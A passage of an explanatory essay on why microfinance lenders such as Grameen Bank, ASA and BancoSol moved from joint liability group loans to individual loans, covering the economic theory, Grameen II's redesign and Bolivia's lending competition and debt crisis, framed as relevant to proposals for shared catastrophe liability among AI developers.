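# Why microfinance lenders moved from joint liability to individual loans, and what this implies for shared liability among AI developers

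## How joint liability loans work and why economists expected them to be repaid

Microfinance is the lending of small sums to people too poor to offer a bank collateral. Its best-known lender is Grameen Bank, which the economist Muhammad Yunus started as a project in rural Bangladesh in 1976. The best-known rule in microfinance is joint liability, under which borrowers form small groups and are responsible for each other's loans. If one member doesn't repay, the others must repay for her or lose their own access to credit. Under individual liability, the ordinary alternative, a borrower is responsible only for her own loan.

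Grameen, BancoSol of Bolivia and ASA of Bangladesh pioneered joint liability but have since moved to individual liability, according to *Commercialization and the Decline of Joint Liability Microcredit* (De Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak, 2018). In *Microfinance Beyond Group Lending*, first circulated in 1998, Armendariz and Morduch observed that Grameen and BancoSol had dropped group loans for their wealthier and best-established borrowers, whom the format tended to hold back. Yet joint liability had seemed to work, and economists had good theories of why it should. Early estimates put Grameen's default rate at about 2%, against 60 to 70% for comparable loans from conventional lenders. *Screening by the Company You Keep* (Ghatak, 2000) quotes both the early Grameen figure and a later estimate of 7.8%, which is still remarkably low for loans without collateral. Why lenders abandoned the rule now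 matters outside banking, since some people propose a similar one for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, which would jointly pay for catastrophes that the responsible company could not afford.

### One borrower's loan

Under what Grameen now calls its "classic" system, a landless woman in a Bangladeshi village in the 1990s first had to find four other women from the same village. This could take a while because, as Yunus reported, prospective members often screened one another out before settling on a final five. Bank staff then trained the group, and according to the management-case publisher ICMR, the five had to pass an oral exam on the bank's rules. They joined a centre, a cluster of groups that met every week with a visiting bank worker. Each woman began depositing a small weekly sum in savings before anyone had borrowed anything.

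The bank then lends to two members first and watches their repayments for a month or two. If it is satisfied, it lends to two more, and it lends to the fifth only after the first four have kept up their repayments (Guttman 2007). If our borrower is fifth, she waits months for a loan that depends on her neighbours' repayments.

Her loan runs for a year. According to MicroSave (2005), a research organisation that followed the bank closely, she repays it in fifty equal weekly instalments, each 2% of the principal, plus interest of 10% on the original sum. On a loan of 3,000 taka, at the top of the usual range for such loans, she pays 60 taka of principal and 6 of interest every week. Because her balance falls over the year, the true annual rate is about 20%. A village moneylender might have charged 150%. She pays at the centre meeting, where the other members can see whether she has the money.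 She doesn't have to wait for her sewing machine or tea stall to turn a profit. Rutherford notes in *What Is Grameen II?* that households could often pay the instalments out of their regular cash flow.

The Group Fund holds the members' compulsory savings, a 5% fee on each new loan and any fines. A member can borrow from it for a funeral or a wedding. The bank also adds a surcharge to interest to finance an Emergency Fund, which insures against disaster, death and default.

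If she misses a payment, her fellow members come under pressure to find out why and, if the trouble is genuine, to lend her the instalment. The shared funds may cover what they cannot. If she still defaults, all five lose their access to Grameen credit, as *The economics of lending with joint liability* (Ghatak and Guinnane, 1999) describes the rule. The other groups in the centre lose only through the shared funds. Accounts differ on how far the members were guarantors in the strict sense. Rutherford writes that they borrowed as individuals and agreed to help one another in difficulty, while a 1988 newspaper report called them co-guarantors. Either way, the strongest penalty was the loss of future loans.

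A borrower who repays on schedule finishes after fifty weeks and can borrow again, usually a larger amount. The size of the new loan depends on how the whole group has behaved. But repaying on time doesn't prove that her business prospered. *Micro-credit initiatives for equitable and sustainable development* (Rahman, 1998) found that many borrowers in one village kept to schedule by using new loans to pay off old ones, while their debts and the tension at home grew.

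### Separating joint liability from the rest of the package

Joint liability was one of at least half a dozen devices this loan used to get money back. In *Group versus Individual Liability*, Giné and Karlan (2009) separate group lending from joint liability, the distinction that matters most for judging the evidence. In group lending, some part of the process runs through a group, even if members share only a time and place for paying. Joint liability is a contract term under which each borrower also guarantees the others' loans. A lender can use group lending without joint liability. ASA's clients have continued to meet in groups while each owes only her own debt, and Grameen kept its groups of five and its centres when it later banned joint financial liability.

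Several of the other devices could also work for a lone borrower. She has a reason to repay if doing so lets her take out another, larger loan. This is the future-credit incentive, which economists call a dynamic incentive. Joint liability strengthens it by making each woman's next loan depend on four other people, but a bank can also make it depend on her alone. Weekly instalments reveal repayment problems early, whoever is liable, and paying in public puts a borrower's reputation at stake even if nobody else has to cover for her. Group meetings also save staff time. Ghatak and Guinnane report that in an early scheme in Malawi, individual loans were repaid at about the same rate as group loans but took far more effort to collect.

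Malawi also offers an early case of a lender removing joint liability but keeping the groups. In April 1992 the Smallholder Agricultural Credit Administration, a government lender to farmers, began to let anyone who had repaid borrow again, whatever the other members of the same farmers' club still owed. Repayment collapsed, but a drought ruined the maize crop in the same period, and a rumour spread, in an election year, that the government had postponed everyone's debts, so it is unclear how much of the collapse the rule change caused. When Ghatak and Guinnane surveyed the field in 1999, they found no study that measured how much each method used by lenders like Grameen contributed to their success. The theories that follow explain how joint liability could raise repayment, but the size of its effect was still unknown.

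### What a neighbour knows and can do

**Choosing safe borrowers.** Suppose a village contains safe and risky borrowers and the bank cannot tell them apart. It has to charge everyone the same interest rate, high enough to cover the risky borrowers' defaults. The safe borrowers, who nearly always repay, end up paying for those defaults, and some stop borrowing. The remaining borrowers are riskier on average, so the bank has reason to raise the rate again. Economists call this problem adverse selection. The usual remedy is collateral, which safe borrowers pledge more readily than risky ones, but Grameen's clients had none.

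Borrowers' neighbours, however, know who is careful. *Group lending, local information and peer selection* (Ghatak 1999) models what happens when people with this knowledge choose their own partners under joint liability. Everyone prefers a safe partner, but safe borrowers value one more, because a borrower pays for her partner only when her own project succeeds, and safe borrowers' projects succeed more often. A risky borrower might offer favours, such as free labour, to join a safe group, but she would lose more by compensating its members than she would gain by joining. Borrowers therefore form groups with others of similar risk. All groups sign the same contract, but safe groups pay less on average because they have fewer failures to cover. This brings safe borrowers back to the market, so the interest rate can fall and even risky borrowers may gain. Economists call this use of local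 knowledge to choose partners peer screening.

In *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, Varian (1989) describes a scheme in which the bank interviews one group member at random and rejects the whole group if she is a bad risk. This gives members a reason to keep bad risks out, though a bad risk can try to bribe them to let her in. Varian found that members will refuse the bribe only if their own loans are worth enough to them. Lending to members one after another makes refusal more likely, because a bad risk who borrows early can prevent later members from getting their loans.

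There is some evidence of this kind of screening. A survey of 87 Bangladeshi villages, which Ghatak cites in his later paper, found that Grameen members had more of the unmeasured qualities that make a business profitable. This could be because groups turned weak applicants away, but it could equally be because abler people chose to apply.

Joint liability can discourage borrowers from taking reckless risks with a loan. A borrower may take less care, or more risk, when the bank bears part of any loss, a problem called moral hazard. *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz, 1990) models a borrower choosing between two projects. The safe project has the higher average return, but the risky one pays more if it succeeds, and a borrower who can walk away from failure may prefer it. Her temptation grows with the size of the loan and the interest rate, so a bank that cannot see which project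 she chooses lends her less than she could use productively. Her neighbour can see which one she chooses. If each must repay part of the other's debt when the other fails, both have reason to choose safe projects and hold each other to them, and the bank can safely lend more. Stiglitz called this peer monitoring and gave it most of the credit for Grameen's results.

He acknowledged that joint liability moves risk from a bank, which can bear it, to villagers who are much less able to. His proof that borrowers are still better off applies at low levels of liability, in a group of two whose members can observe each other without effort or expense. It does not show that a poor woman gains from being fully liable for four neighbours' loans.

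Ghatak and Guinnane found a further condition. In their model, joint liability improves repayment only if the partners can agree on how to behave, find out whether each has kept to the agreement, and punish one who has not. If each partner decides alone how hard to work, taking the other's effort as given, joint liability does not improve repayment. Villagers clearly had the information. An observer who did fieldwork among Grameen borrowers found that loan applications often misstated what the money was for, and that the other members knew the real purpose. This does not show whether they would act on what they knew.

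Varian thought group members were more useful when they helped each other than when they policed each other. In his model, a lender gains more from a monitor who makes good conduct easier than from one who makes misconduct harder by the same amount, because help also makes the loan more attractive to the borrower. When members receive their loans in turn, a skilled member who is still waiting can have a reason to teach the woman ahead of her.

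Joint liability reduces how often a bank has to check whether a borrower truly cannot pay. Investigating a claim on a loan of a few thousand taka may cost more than the bank recovers, but if the bank never investigates, anyone can falsely claim to be unable to pay. Economists call this problem costly state verification, and it can rule out very small loans altogether. A neighbor who shares liability for the debt has often already seen whether the borrower's business had customers, and she has a strong reason to challenge a false excuse. The bank then needs to investigate only when the whole group says it cannot pay. In Ghatak and Guinnane's model, this lowers the expected cost of audits and therefore the interest rate. Ghatak and Guinnane also found this use of local knowledge in the records of German credit cooperatives, village lenders that had relied on mutual guarantees since the 1850s.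 In 1892, the cooperative at Leer gave one borrower more time to pay because he and his son had both been ill and potatoes were expensive, which a bank in a distant city would have had trouble confirming.

Joint liability gives borrowers who can repay a stronger reason to do so. A borrower whose project has succeeded may still prefer to keep the money. The courts are slow and she owns little worth seizing, so a bank can do little more than refuse to lend to her again. But her neighbours can shame her, stop helping her, or shut her out of the exchanges of favours that poor households rely on. The relationships and reputation she stands to lose are her social collateral, and group members' use of such penalties is peer pressure. *Group lending, repayment incentives and social collateral* (Besley and Coate, 1995) centres on this pressure. A member whose project has succeeded may repay the loan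 of one whose project has failed, in order to keep her own access to credit, and the threat of her anger discourages the other from defaulting when she could repay.

Borrowers have to believe the penalties will be carried out, and some penalties were severe. Members of one group that borrowed from BRAC, another large Bangladeshi lender, tore down a woman's house because she had not repaid. Irish reformers copied the German cooperatives in 1894 but mostly failed, and some observers thought this was partly because neighbours were too kind to press one another to repay. A former secretary of one cooperative proposed that each cover a wider area, so that outsiders could take the blame for harsh decisions. Ghatak and Guinnane point out that this would have thrown away the local knowledge that was the reason for having a cooperative.

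### Early warnings

The same economists saw several ways the arrangement could go wrong, the simplest being free-riding. Watching a neighbour takes time and reporting her makes an enemy, so each member would rather leave it to someone else. Stiglitz noted that in a large group, each member's share of any one loss is also too small to be worth the trouble. The obvious answer was to keep groups small, and Grameen settled on five members by trial and error. A programme in Ghana with groups of up to 100 had serious difficulty supervising and collecting its loans. Even in a small group, a borrower can free-ride by skipping her payment because she expects a more reliable member to make it for her. The bank has little reason to object, since it gets its money anyway. Giné and Karlan describe the result as a kind of tax on reliable clients. It falls hardest on those with steady incomes, who probably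 have the best chance of borrowing elsewhere.

Collusion is a deeper worry. All four mechanisms depend on neighbours using what they know in the lender's interest, but people who know each other that well can also combine against the lender. They can agree on a false story about a failed harvest, or accept a bad risk in return for favours. *Collusion and group lending with adverse selection* (2000) treats such side deals as part of the lender's problem. It also cites an earlier result by Laffont and N'Guessan that if borrowers are strangers whose risks are unrelated, lending to them as a group does not improve selection. Members must therefore know each other well but not side with each other too readily. Ghatak and Guinnane add that if two partners pool their incomes completely and decide together whether to pay, they will repay exactly as much under individual liability as under joint liability,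 because they would have covered for each other anyway. *Using repayment data to test across models of joint liability lending*, an early statistical test, found that groups whose members shared more with one another repaid less well, while groups in villages more likely to cut a defaulter off from all lending repaid better. These are correlations, and groups that share a lot may differ in other ways, but they count against the assumption that a closer-knit group is always a better credit risk.

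Finally, Besley and Coate's own analysis shows that joint liability can lead a borrower to default on a loan she would otherwise have repaid. Suppose one member cannot pay, and her partner has earned enough to repay her own loan but would struggle to repay both. Under individual liability, the partner would repay her loan and borrow again next year. Under joint liability, she gains nothing by repaying only her own loan, because the bank will refuse to lend to her again unless both are repaid. So she keeps the money, and the lender loses two loans instead of one. Strong social penalties can prevent this by punishing the partner for defaulting too. Where they are weak, repayment depends on how often successful members can afford to cover unsuccessful ones' loans, and few can after a flood or drought hits the whole village.

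If a lender enforces the rule against such a group, it expels women who were willing to pay, but if it makes exceptions, borrowers learn that it won't always carry out the threat. Giné and Karlan remark that many lenders with joint liability rules do not enforce them in practice. At the Philippine bank they studied, individual loan officers decided whether to do so.

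## Why Grameen Bank ended group liability in Grameen II

In the late 1990s, so many Grameen borrowers fell behind that the bank could no longer treat default as a problem confined to an occasional group. Yunus (2001) acknowledged in a newspaper reply to his critics that 15% of the bank's 2.4 million borrowers were having difficulty repaying at the end of 2001. By then, Grameen was replacing most of its loan and savings rules with a new set called Grameen II, under which no member was responsible for another member's loan.

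### How repayment went wrong

Grameen's repayment trouble began before the 1998 flood that Yunus blamed for much of it. Pearl and Phillips (2001) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Grameen Bank, Which Pioneered Loans For the Poor, Has Hit a Repayment Snag* that 0.7% of Grameen's loans were more than two years overdue in the mid-1990s and 4.6% in 1997. The loans in the 1997 figure had fallen due by 1995, well before the flood. By 2001 that share had reached 10%, and 19% of loans were at least one year overdue. In Tangail, the district where Yunus had once shown sceptical government bankers that landless women would repay, 32.1% were two years overdue. In his reply, Yunus accepted a repayment rate of 90% but complained that the newspaper had ignored the improvement under way.

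Even these figures showed repayment problems late. *Grameen II* (Rutherford, Maniruzzaman and Sinha 2006), the final report of a three-year study in the villages, explains that classic Grameen did not count a loan as at risk until a year after its term had ended. A woman who stopped paying in the second month of a one-year loan could go almost two years without appearing in the statistics. *The Story of the Grameen Bank* (Hulme 2008) recalls that people working in Bangladesh also increasingly heard that branch managers were giving defaulters new loans to pay off the old ones, which hid the defaults.

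The loan's terms were part of the cause. Borrowers could not pay ahead in a good month or pay less in a bad one, and the weekly payment rose as loans grew. When a borrower was in trouble, Grameen usually gave her another loan on similar terms. Yunus later admitted that the rules for returning to good standing were hard to meet, so women who had fallen behind tended to stay behind.

Then the flood put half the country under water for ten weeks. Grameen stopped collecting instalments until January 1999, according to ICMR, and issued new loans to people who still owed money on old ones. Yunus wrote that the bank told borrowers not to worry about the old debts, which it would turn into long-term loans, but it never changed the status of those debts in its books. Some borrowers found the combined repayments too large and stopped paying.

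Default also spread from one borrower to another, which Yunus called a "multiplier effect." This fits Besley and Coate's warning that one default can lead to another under joint liability. But borrowers may simply have noticed that little happened to defaulters, which they could also have noticed under individual liability. Yunus blamed the crisis on rigid rules, not joint liability.

Some groups colluded to stop paying, as economists had feared. Munjurani Sharkan, who became leader of a group in Tangail in 1986, told Pearl and Phillips that she used to start removing the tin roofs of members who paid late. Later her whole group stopped paying in protest over the group fund, because many members wanted to withdraw their savings. A former director of Grameen Trust, which helps lenders abroad copy the bank, described groups threatening to stop paying unless Grameen gave a particular member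 5,000 taka.

### The redesign

Grameen's managers had been testing remedies throughout the crisis. In early 2000 they combined these into one plan, and between March 2001 and August 2002 they moved all of the bank's roughly 1,200 branches to the new rules. They kept the groups of five, the weekly centre meetings and the branch staff. Rutherford and colleagues followed three branches, a good performer, a middling one and a very poor one, and found that staff adopted some changes at once and hardly used others.

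| | Classic Grameen | Grameen II rules | Practice in the villages by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of loan | One year | Three months to three years or more | Still one year for most ordinary loans |
| Weekly payments | Equal, with no early repayment | May vary; early repayment allowed | Still equal |
| Extra cash during a loan | Separate seasonal, housing and other loans | "Top-up" after 26 weeks | Top-ups popular |
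| Serious arrears | No easy way back | New schedule through a "flexi" loan | Common for old debts, rare for new ones |
| Members' savings | Group fund and compulsory savings | Personal accounts and a pension plan | Free withdrawals from personal accounts, after early resistance from staff |
| Deposits from the public | Accepted but little advertised | Actively sought | Fast growth |
| Another member's debt | Disputed | No duty to pay | Pressure to cover the day's shortfall |

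The basic loan replaced the old general loan and most of its offshoots. It includes a top-up, which lets a borrower re-borrow what she has repaid. MicroSave's *Grameen II and Portfolios of the Poor* (2010) gives the example of a woman who has repaid $100 of a $200 loan and can borrow $100 again. She gets new cash halfway through repayment without ever owing more than the original $200.

Staff were much warier of payments that varied from week to week. They said husbands often supplied the money and would suspect their wives of cheating if the amount changed. One branch manager told the researchers that Grameen ran on the rhythm of equal payments, and that upsetting it would endanger the whole method. Head office wanted staff to use the new options as they saw fit, so their caution largely decided which options borrowers got.

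### What happens to a borrower who stops paying

*Grameen II At the end of 2003* (Rutherford, Maniruzzaman and Sinha, 2004), an earlier report from the same study, describes the new rules. Suppose a woman has a one-year basic loan and her husband falls ill in the third month. Each payment she misses lowers her loan ceiling, the most she can borrow next time, by 2%. Her group and the bank worker discuss the problem, and other members may lend her the week's money. If she can manage until the twenty-sixth week, she can top up her loan and pay them back. Some workers instead extended the loan without handing over new cash, which halved the weekly payment.

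The bank offers a borrower a flexi loan only if she misses ten payments in a row or is behind when it reviews her loan after six months. She and the bank worker agree on a new term and new payments, with no fixed limits on either. The bank sets aside half of what she owes in case she does not repay, and she cannot withdraw her savings until she has paid off the flexi loan. Every six months she can borrow back what she has repaid, or up to twice as much if her record is excellent, but her debt can never exceed the original loan. Once she has paid off the flexi loan, she can take basic loans again, with a ceiling anywhere from a beginner's level to her old one, depending partly on the other members' advice.

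Belatun Begum, a borrower whom Pearl and Phillips met, stopped repaying her loan when she had to provide dowries for two daughters. She accepted Grameen's offer to cut her weekly payment from 200 taka to 50 for six months, after which she could borrow twice what she had repaid, or about 2,600 taka.

A borrower who refuses a flexi loan becomes a defaulter, and the bank sets aside money to cover the whole debt. A borrower who accepts one but falls behind again can renegotiate. At the end of the third year the bank writes off any remaining debt, though its workers keep trying to collect it and earn a percentage of what they recover.

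The bank worker may not at any stage require the other members to pay, but Grameen kept some collective incentives. A borrower with a perfect record can earn a 10% rise in her loan ceiling, and a further 10% if everyone else at her centre has also repaid in full, so one defaulter can deprive each of thirty to fifty women of that second increase. Frequent absence or missed payments may also delay or reduce other members' loans. For its largest loans, above 100,000 taka, Grameen also asked for two guarantors and a mortgage.

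### What the old rule had required

How much Grameen changed depends on what it had required before, and Yunus denies that it ever practised joint liability. In December 2002 he told Rutherford and the economist Jonathan Morduch that he had never intended the group or the centre to guarantee its members' loans. He said he had expected members to help one another solve the problems behind a missed payment, and that economists had imagined the joint liability. His 1982 pamphlet on the Grameen project, the first published account of the method, supports his claim, since Rutherford and colleagues found no mention of joint liability in it.

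Other evidence counts against him. Well before Grameen II, Yunus wrote a rule that members should never have to cover a struggling member's payments for more than four weeks in a row. He would hardly have needed that limit if staff had not been making members pay. Rutherford and colleagues also think that a version of the bank's lending procedures published by Grameen in 1994 suggests the bank at some stage recommended a "harder" form of joint liability. By this they mean that members promise to make up another member's shortfall and the bank refuses new credit while anyone is overdue. They do not say whether the 1994 procedures contained both conditions.

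Many observers of classic Grameen saw staff ask members to repay the loans of women who had absconded, or to make up the shortfall at a weekly meeting, and Yunus accepted that this sometimes happened. It seems most likely that classic Grameen not only withheld loans but sometimes made members pay for one another. For a time, its rules tolerated this for up to four weeks. But there is no good evidence of a uniform rule that four women must repay all of a fifth woman's debt.

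Grameen formally banned joint liability partly because the practice was already in decline. Stricter forms of it had been falling out of use in Bangladesh during the 1990s, partly because it makes little sense to refuse a loan to a good client when someone else is overdue. Yunus also wanted what he called "tension-free microcredit", and the flexi loan gave the bank another way to deal with a borrower who could not pay. FinDev Gateway's *Lessons from the Grameen II Revolution* warns that the end of the group guarantee would challenge the basic operating principles of many lenders that had copied Grameen.

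### Pressure after the ban

Weekly meetings changed much less than the rules. Rutherford and colleagues saw bank workers refuse to end a meeting, process a loan or authorise a withdrawal until they had collected every payment due, or at least a firm promise of payment. The researchers called this "meeting-day joint liability". It fell hardest on members known to have cash, such as a woman receiving a loan that day. They often felt obliged to lend to a member who was short, which could cause resentment.

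Bank workers relied on such pressure partly because they disliked the official alternative, the flexi loan. One branch manager said he would do anything to avoid issuing one. Head office had encouraged this attitude by challenging branches to become "flexi-free". Even Chikundi, the weakest of the three branches, moved only 26 basic loans to flexi terms in the eighteen months to September 2003.

Members did become less exposed to one another's bad debts, however. Rutherford's *The New Loan Arrangements* describes an informal understanding that members would help one another make full payment each week, with short-term loans if necessary, but staff would not ask them to cover a loan that went completely bad. He thought this had removed some of what discouraged members from struggling to pay on time. The researchers still found a few exceptions, in which staff recovered losses by taking a little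 from each new loan or by collecting five taka a week from every member.

Meetings could still go badly under Grameen II. At one centre in November 2004, 23 of 50 members turned up, and the bank worker refused to accept their payments because so many others were missing. He then refused to let one woman withdraw 500 taka from her savings. She walked out, the meeting broke up in a quarrel, and he collected the remaining instalments from house to house. At another centre, meetings were calm and repayment problems were rare, but that centre had also run well under the old rules.

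Flexible rules did not protect every borrower. Of thirty former members the researchers studied, seventeen had left because they had trouble repaying. One was a woman whose son, a rickshaw driver, fell sick. She asked to withdraw some of her savings, as the new rules should have allowed, but the bank refused. She fell further behind on her payments and had to leave.

### Growth and repayment afterwards

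Grameen recovered quickly. It had taken 27 years to reach 2.5 million members and doubled that number in the three years after it completed the change. Rutherford and colleagues report that deposits tripled over the same three years and that annual profit rose from about 60 million taka in 2001 and 2002 to 422 million in 2004. Grameen told the *Journal* that rescheduled loans were about a fifth of its portfolio in 2001. At the end of 2005, they were less than 6%.

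Some of the early improvement in repayment came from reclassifying overdue loans. When Grameen moved an overdue loan to a flexi schedule, it began to measure repayment against the new schedule. The repayment rate could then rise before the borrower had made up her missed payments, so the old and new rates are not comparable. Pearl and Phillips suspected that the bank was merely delaying defaults. Later figures are evidence against the worst version of that suspicion, because the share of rescheduled loans kept falling and Grameen set aside far more money for losses.

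None of this shows what effect ending joint liability had. In the same few years, borrowers gained access to their savings and to cash halfway through a loan, and either could help a woman through a bad month whoever was liable for her debt. The bank was also taking on a great many new members, and borrowers rarely default on small first loans. Hulme believes that grants from aid donors absorbed some of the losses. Rutherford and colleagues thought that better staff procedures and morale, after many branches had recovered from the flood, might explain at least as much of the improvement in collection as the new products did.

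Comparing branches doesn't isolate the effect of ending group liability. At Chikundi, flexi and overdue loans fell from 21% of the portfolio at the end of 2001 to 6% in mid-2003, while Saherkhali, the best of the three branches, had few arrears to begin with. But both branches moved from the same old rules to the same package of new ones. To measure the effect of group liability, Grameen would have had to drop it in some branches while changing nothing else, and keep it in similar branches for comparison.

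Repayment later weakened again, although Grameen had not returned to joint liability. The rate fell from 97.81% to 96.55% in the second half of 2009, the sharpest drop that Grameen had published, according to the Center for Global Development's *Grameen Bank Portfolio Continues Deteriorating* (2012). Even a small shortfall matters because the bank lends the same money about twice a year. In a one-year loan with weekly payments, the average taka is repaid after six months and then lent again. If 5% is never repaid each time, the bank loses about 10% of its capital in a year. At 96.55% the loss would be about 7%, although some of the missing payments were only late. The think tank had explained this arithmetic in *Grameen Bank, Which Pioneered Loans For the Poor, Has Hit a Repayment Snag* (2010), a post named after the *Journal* article. It also noted that arrears had risen sharply whenever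 Grameen stopped growing, which is another reason not to credit the new rules with all of the recovery.

Grameen has continued to lend with individual liability. Banglapedia's *Grameen Bank* describes the borrower as solely responsible for her loan, but adds that group members are informally responsible for one another. Wikipedia's *Grameen Bank* lists 2,568 branches in 2022, up from about 1,700 at the end of 2005.

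### ASA without liable groups

ASA moved to individual liability before Grameen did. In 2001 it had 1.5 million borrowers, and only 0.7% of its loans were even a week overdue, while 19% of Grameen's were a year overdue. Pearl and Phillips report that ASA had dropped borrower groups and that its staff pressured husbands and other relatives when a woman missed a payment. Its managing director, Shafiqual Haque Choudhury, thought Grameen's approach ingenious but outdated, and said that ASA could never cover its costs by using it.

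A lender in Bangladesh could therefore collect many very small loans without making borrowers guarantee one another. The comparison can't show that individual liability made ASA's record better, because the two lenders also differed in their costs and management, and ASA did not have Grameen's backlog of old debts.

ASA also used pressure from neighbours. Its clients still paid at meetings, and Rutherford and colleagues observed that its staff, like BRAC's, used much the same tactics as Grameen's to get every payment before anyone went home. In 2004 a woman named Sakhina in northern Bangladesh told the researchers that she was leaving her lender because her husband was furious about how long the meetings lasted. She said that BRAC, ASA and Grameen were all the same, and that they sometimes kept the women sitting there all day.

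## Why BancoSol moved to individual loans

BancoSol opened in 1992 as a group lender. By the mid-1990s, small traders in La Paz, Bolivia, could borrow in a group from BancoSol or alone from one of its rivals. By the late 2010s, about 98% of BancoSol's lending went to individuals.

BancoSol grew out of PRODEM, a charity that began lending in 1987. Bolivia had just been through hyperinflation, and job losses in the mines and the public sector had pushed many thousands of people into self-employment. PRODEM depended on donors, whose money was too inflexible to keep up with demand, so its backers created a commercial bank that could also take deposits. PRODEM transferred about 14,300 clients and $3.96 million in loans to the new bank, along with its staff and lending method (Gonzalez-Vega, Schreiner and colleagues, 1996, *BancoSol*). By late 1994 BancoSol had more than 60,000 borrowers, the most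 of any microfinance lender in Latin America. Charities and development bodies owned three-quarters of it and expected a profit, which they would probably reinvest to reach more poor people.

### The solidarity-group loan

PRODEM lent through solidarity groups. *Microfinanzas en Bolivia* (MacLean, 2005) describes how Bolivian lenders generally ran these loans. Three to five people with businesses of similar size, often stallholders in the same market, formed a group and guaranteed one another's loans. One of them dealt with the lender and was responsible for the payments. A loan officer explained the terms and checked that the businesses existed, but did not study each one's finances. In the cities, each member usually borrowed between $100 and $800 for three or four months and paid every week or fortnight. If the whole group repaid on time, its members could move up a fixed scale to larger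 loans.

BancoSol took about a decade to move most of its lending out of these groups. Joint liability loans still dominated its portfolio in 1996. By 1998, Armendariz and Morduch had reported that the bank no longer required groups for its best-established clients. According to Marconi and Mosley's *Bolivia during the global crisis 1998-2004* (2005), most of BancoSol's lending was outside solidarity groups by about 2003. *History of BancoSol*, written around 2016 by Triodos Investment Management, one of the bank's shareholders, gives the share of individual loans as 98%. The bank's chief executive, Kurt Koenigsfest, gave almost the same figure in December 2018, when the portfolio was $1.6 billion. By about 2023, BancoSol reported $2.355 billion in loans to 365,447 entrepreneurs.

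### Lending against cash flow

BancoSol's most important rival was Caja Los Andes, which lent only to individuals and assessed borrowers using a system designed by IPC, a German consultancy. In 1995 it took over the three-year-old urban loan portfolio of its parent charity, Procrédito (Reinsch, Azevedo and colleagues, *Caja Los Andes (Bolivia) diversifies into rural lending*). Another charity, FIE, had been making individual loans in La Paz for longer. One of its founders, Pilar Ramírez, asked why the poor should have to form groups to get a loan when richer people did not.

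Both lenders had to gather for themselves the information that a solidarity group was supposed to have about its members. Suppose a seamstress applies for a loan. She keeps no accounts, so the officer visits her workshop and draws some up by asking how long she has been in business, what she buys and what she sells. He enters her answers on a standard form and projects her income over the life of the loan. If she has $100 a month left after paying for the business and her family's needs, her monthly instalments have to be less than that. He also assesses her character, how orderly she is, and how she gets on with her employees and her husband, who probably helps run the business.

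The officer then checks whether she is behind on any other debt and presents her case to a credit committee, where his colleagues can question his figures. Some lenders also take jewellery or household goods as security, but MacLean describes this as a supplement for cases where the borrower dies or suffers some other disaster. The decision depends mainly on whether she can pay. If she misses an instalment, the lender follows up strictly, and if she repays well, she can expect another loan, whatever her neighbours do.

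Assessing each borrower this way is expensive. Group lenders thought it neither possible nor efficient to analyse every small business, and relied on the members' guarantee to make up for what they didn't know. If an assessment costs $40, that is 20% of a $200 loan but only 2% of a $2,000 loan. Caja Los Andes therefore had good reason to look for borrowers who needed larger loans. Because its officers had worked out what each borrower could repay, it could make those loans without a neighbour's guarantee.

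### Who leaves the group

*Microfinance Market Niches and Client Profiles in Bolivia* (Gonzalez-Vega, Meyer et al., 1996) reports the results of interviews that Ohio State University researchers held with 622 clients of five Bolivian lenders in late 1995. Clients of Caja Los Andes and FIE were on average the least poor and had the largest loans, both in dollars and relative to their sales. BancoSol's clients came next, followed by those of two rural lenders that also used groups. But the lenders' markets overlapped a good deal, so many of BancoSol's clients could plausibly have borrowed from Caja Los Andes. Most clients were satisfied with their lender, and they were least happy with the size of their loans. The researchers concluded that joint liability suited very poor people but that borrowers eventually outgrew it.

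For example, suppose four stallholders each start with a $300 loan. After a few years, three of them still want about that much, but the fourth wants $2,000 to stock a shop. Her partners would have to guarantee more than twice their own combined debt. They could never pay that much if she defaulted, but if they refuse to guarantee it, her business is stuck with a loan that is too small.

MacLean writes that some Bolivian lenders were careless about keeping the members of a group alike, and that one member sometimes received a loan more than twice as large as the others'. When that member became insolvent, the smaller borrowers had to pay the debt. This reverses the usual complaint about joint liability, that the strongest member pays for the weakest.

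A lender like Caja Los Andes lets the fourth stallholder leave the group for an individual loan. Navajas, Conning and Gonzalez-Vega (2003) studied the competition between BancoSol and Caja Los Andes and argued that Caja Los Andes would draw away BancoSol's more productive clients, who gained most from a loan fitted to their business. A trader who needs only $200 has less reason to move, because a loan that small can hardly cover the cost of an assessment.

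Borrowers who stay in the group lose the partner most able to cover a missed payment, and the group lender loses some of its most profitable loans. Navajas and his co-authors thought competition had brought better products and more lending, but had made it harder to subsidise poorer clients with the earnings from richer ones.

Once the lender gives up groups, some of the remaining borrowers may get no loan at all. MacLean found that the number of microfinance borrowers in Bolivia fell after 1999 partly because lenders were abandoning group lending and some group members did not qualify for individual loans. BancoSol went from 74,673 borrowers in 1999 to 50,904 in 2002 while its portfolio stayed at about $82 million, so the average debt rose from roughly $1,100 to $1,600. Bolivia was in a deep recession at the time, so the move away from groups explains only part of the fall in borrowers.

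### The debt crisis

In the second half of the 1990s, BancoSol began to face competition from consumer lenders. *Crisis in Bolivian Microfinance* (Rhyne, 2001) traces the crisis to these lenders, which used a method imported from Chile. Rhyne was not a neutral observer, because she was an executive at ACCION International, a part-owner of BancoSol, but other accounts support much of her story. The consumer lenders had designed their loans for salaried workers. They expected many borrowers to pay late and made money from the fines, whereas a microlender would visit a client the day after a missed payment. They soon lent to market traders as well, and tempted BancoSol's good clients with larger, faster and cheaper loans. The largest consumer lender, Acceso, grew from no clients in 1995 to 90,000 in 1998.

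Many borrowers now had loans from two or more lenders, and some used one to pay off another. BancoSol and PRODEM responded by making bigger loans themselves. Then in 1999 the economy stalled. Brazil's devaluation hurt Bolivian exports. In 2000 the government cut customs duties on goods such as second-hand clothes, which ruined many of the small manufacturers who had borrowed to make new clothes.

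Union organisers began recruiting borrowers into debtors' associations that demanded full debt forgiveness. Members went on hunger strike and accused lenders of humiliating people who could not pay, by hiring mariachi bands to play outside their houses all night or reading their names out on the radio. In October 1999 the associations won a first agreement, in which the lenders promised to consider relief case by case. The movement collapsed when members accused their leaders of fraud. One association turned out to be a pyramid scheme whose leaders collected repayments meant for the microlenders and lent the money out again.

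The protest movement revived under new leaders. On 2 July 2001, protesters carrying dynamite occupied the banking regulator's offices, took its staff hostage and threatened to blow up the building. Two days later the lenders signed a second agreement. Rhyne, writing that year, called the concessions minor, but Marconi and Mosley describe massive debt rescheduling and some outright cancellations. All three agree that the protests weakened borrowers' willingness to repay.

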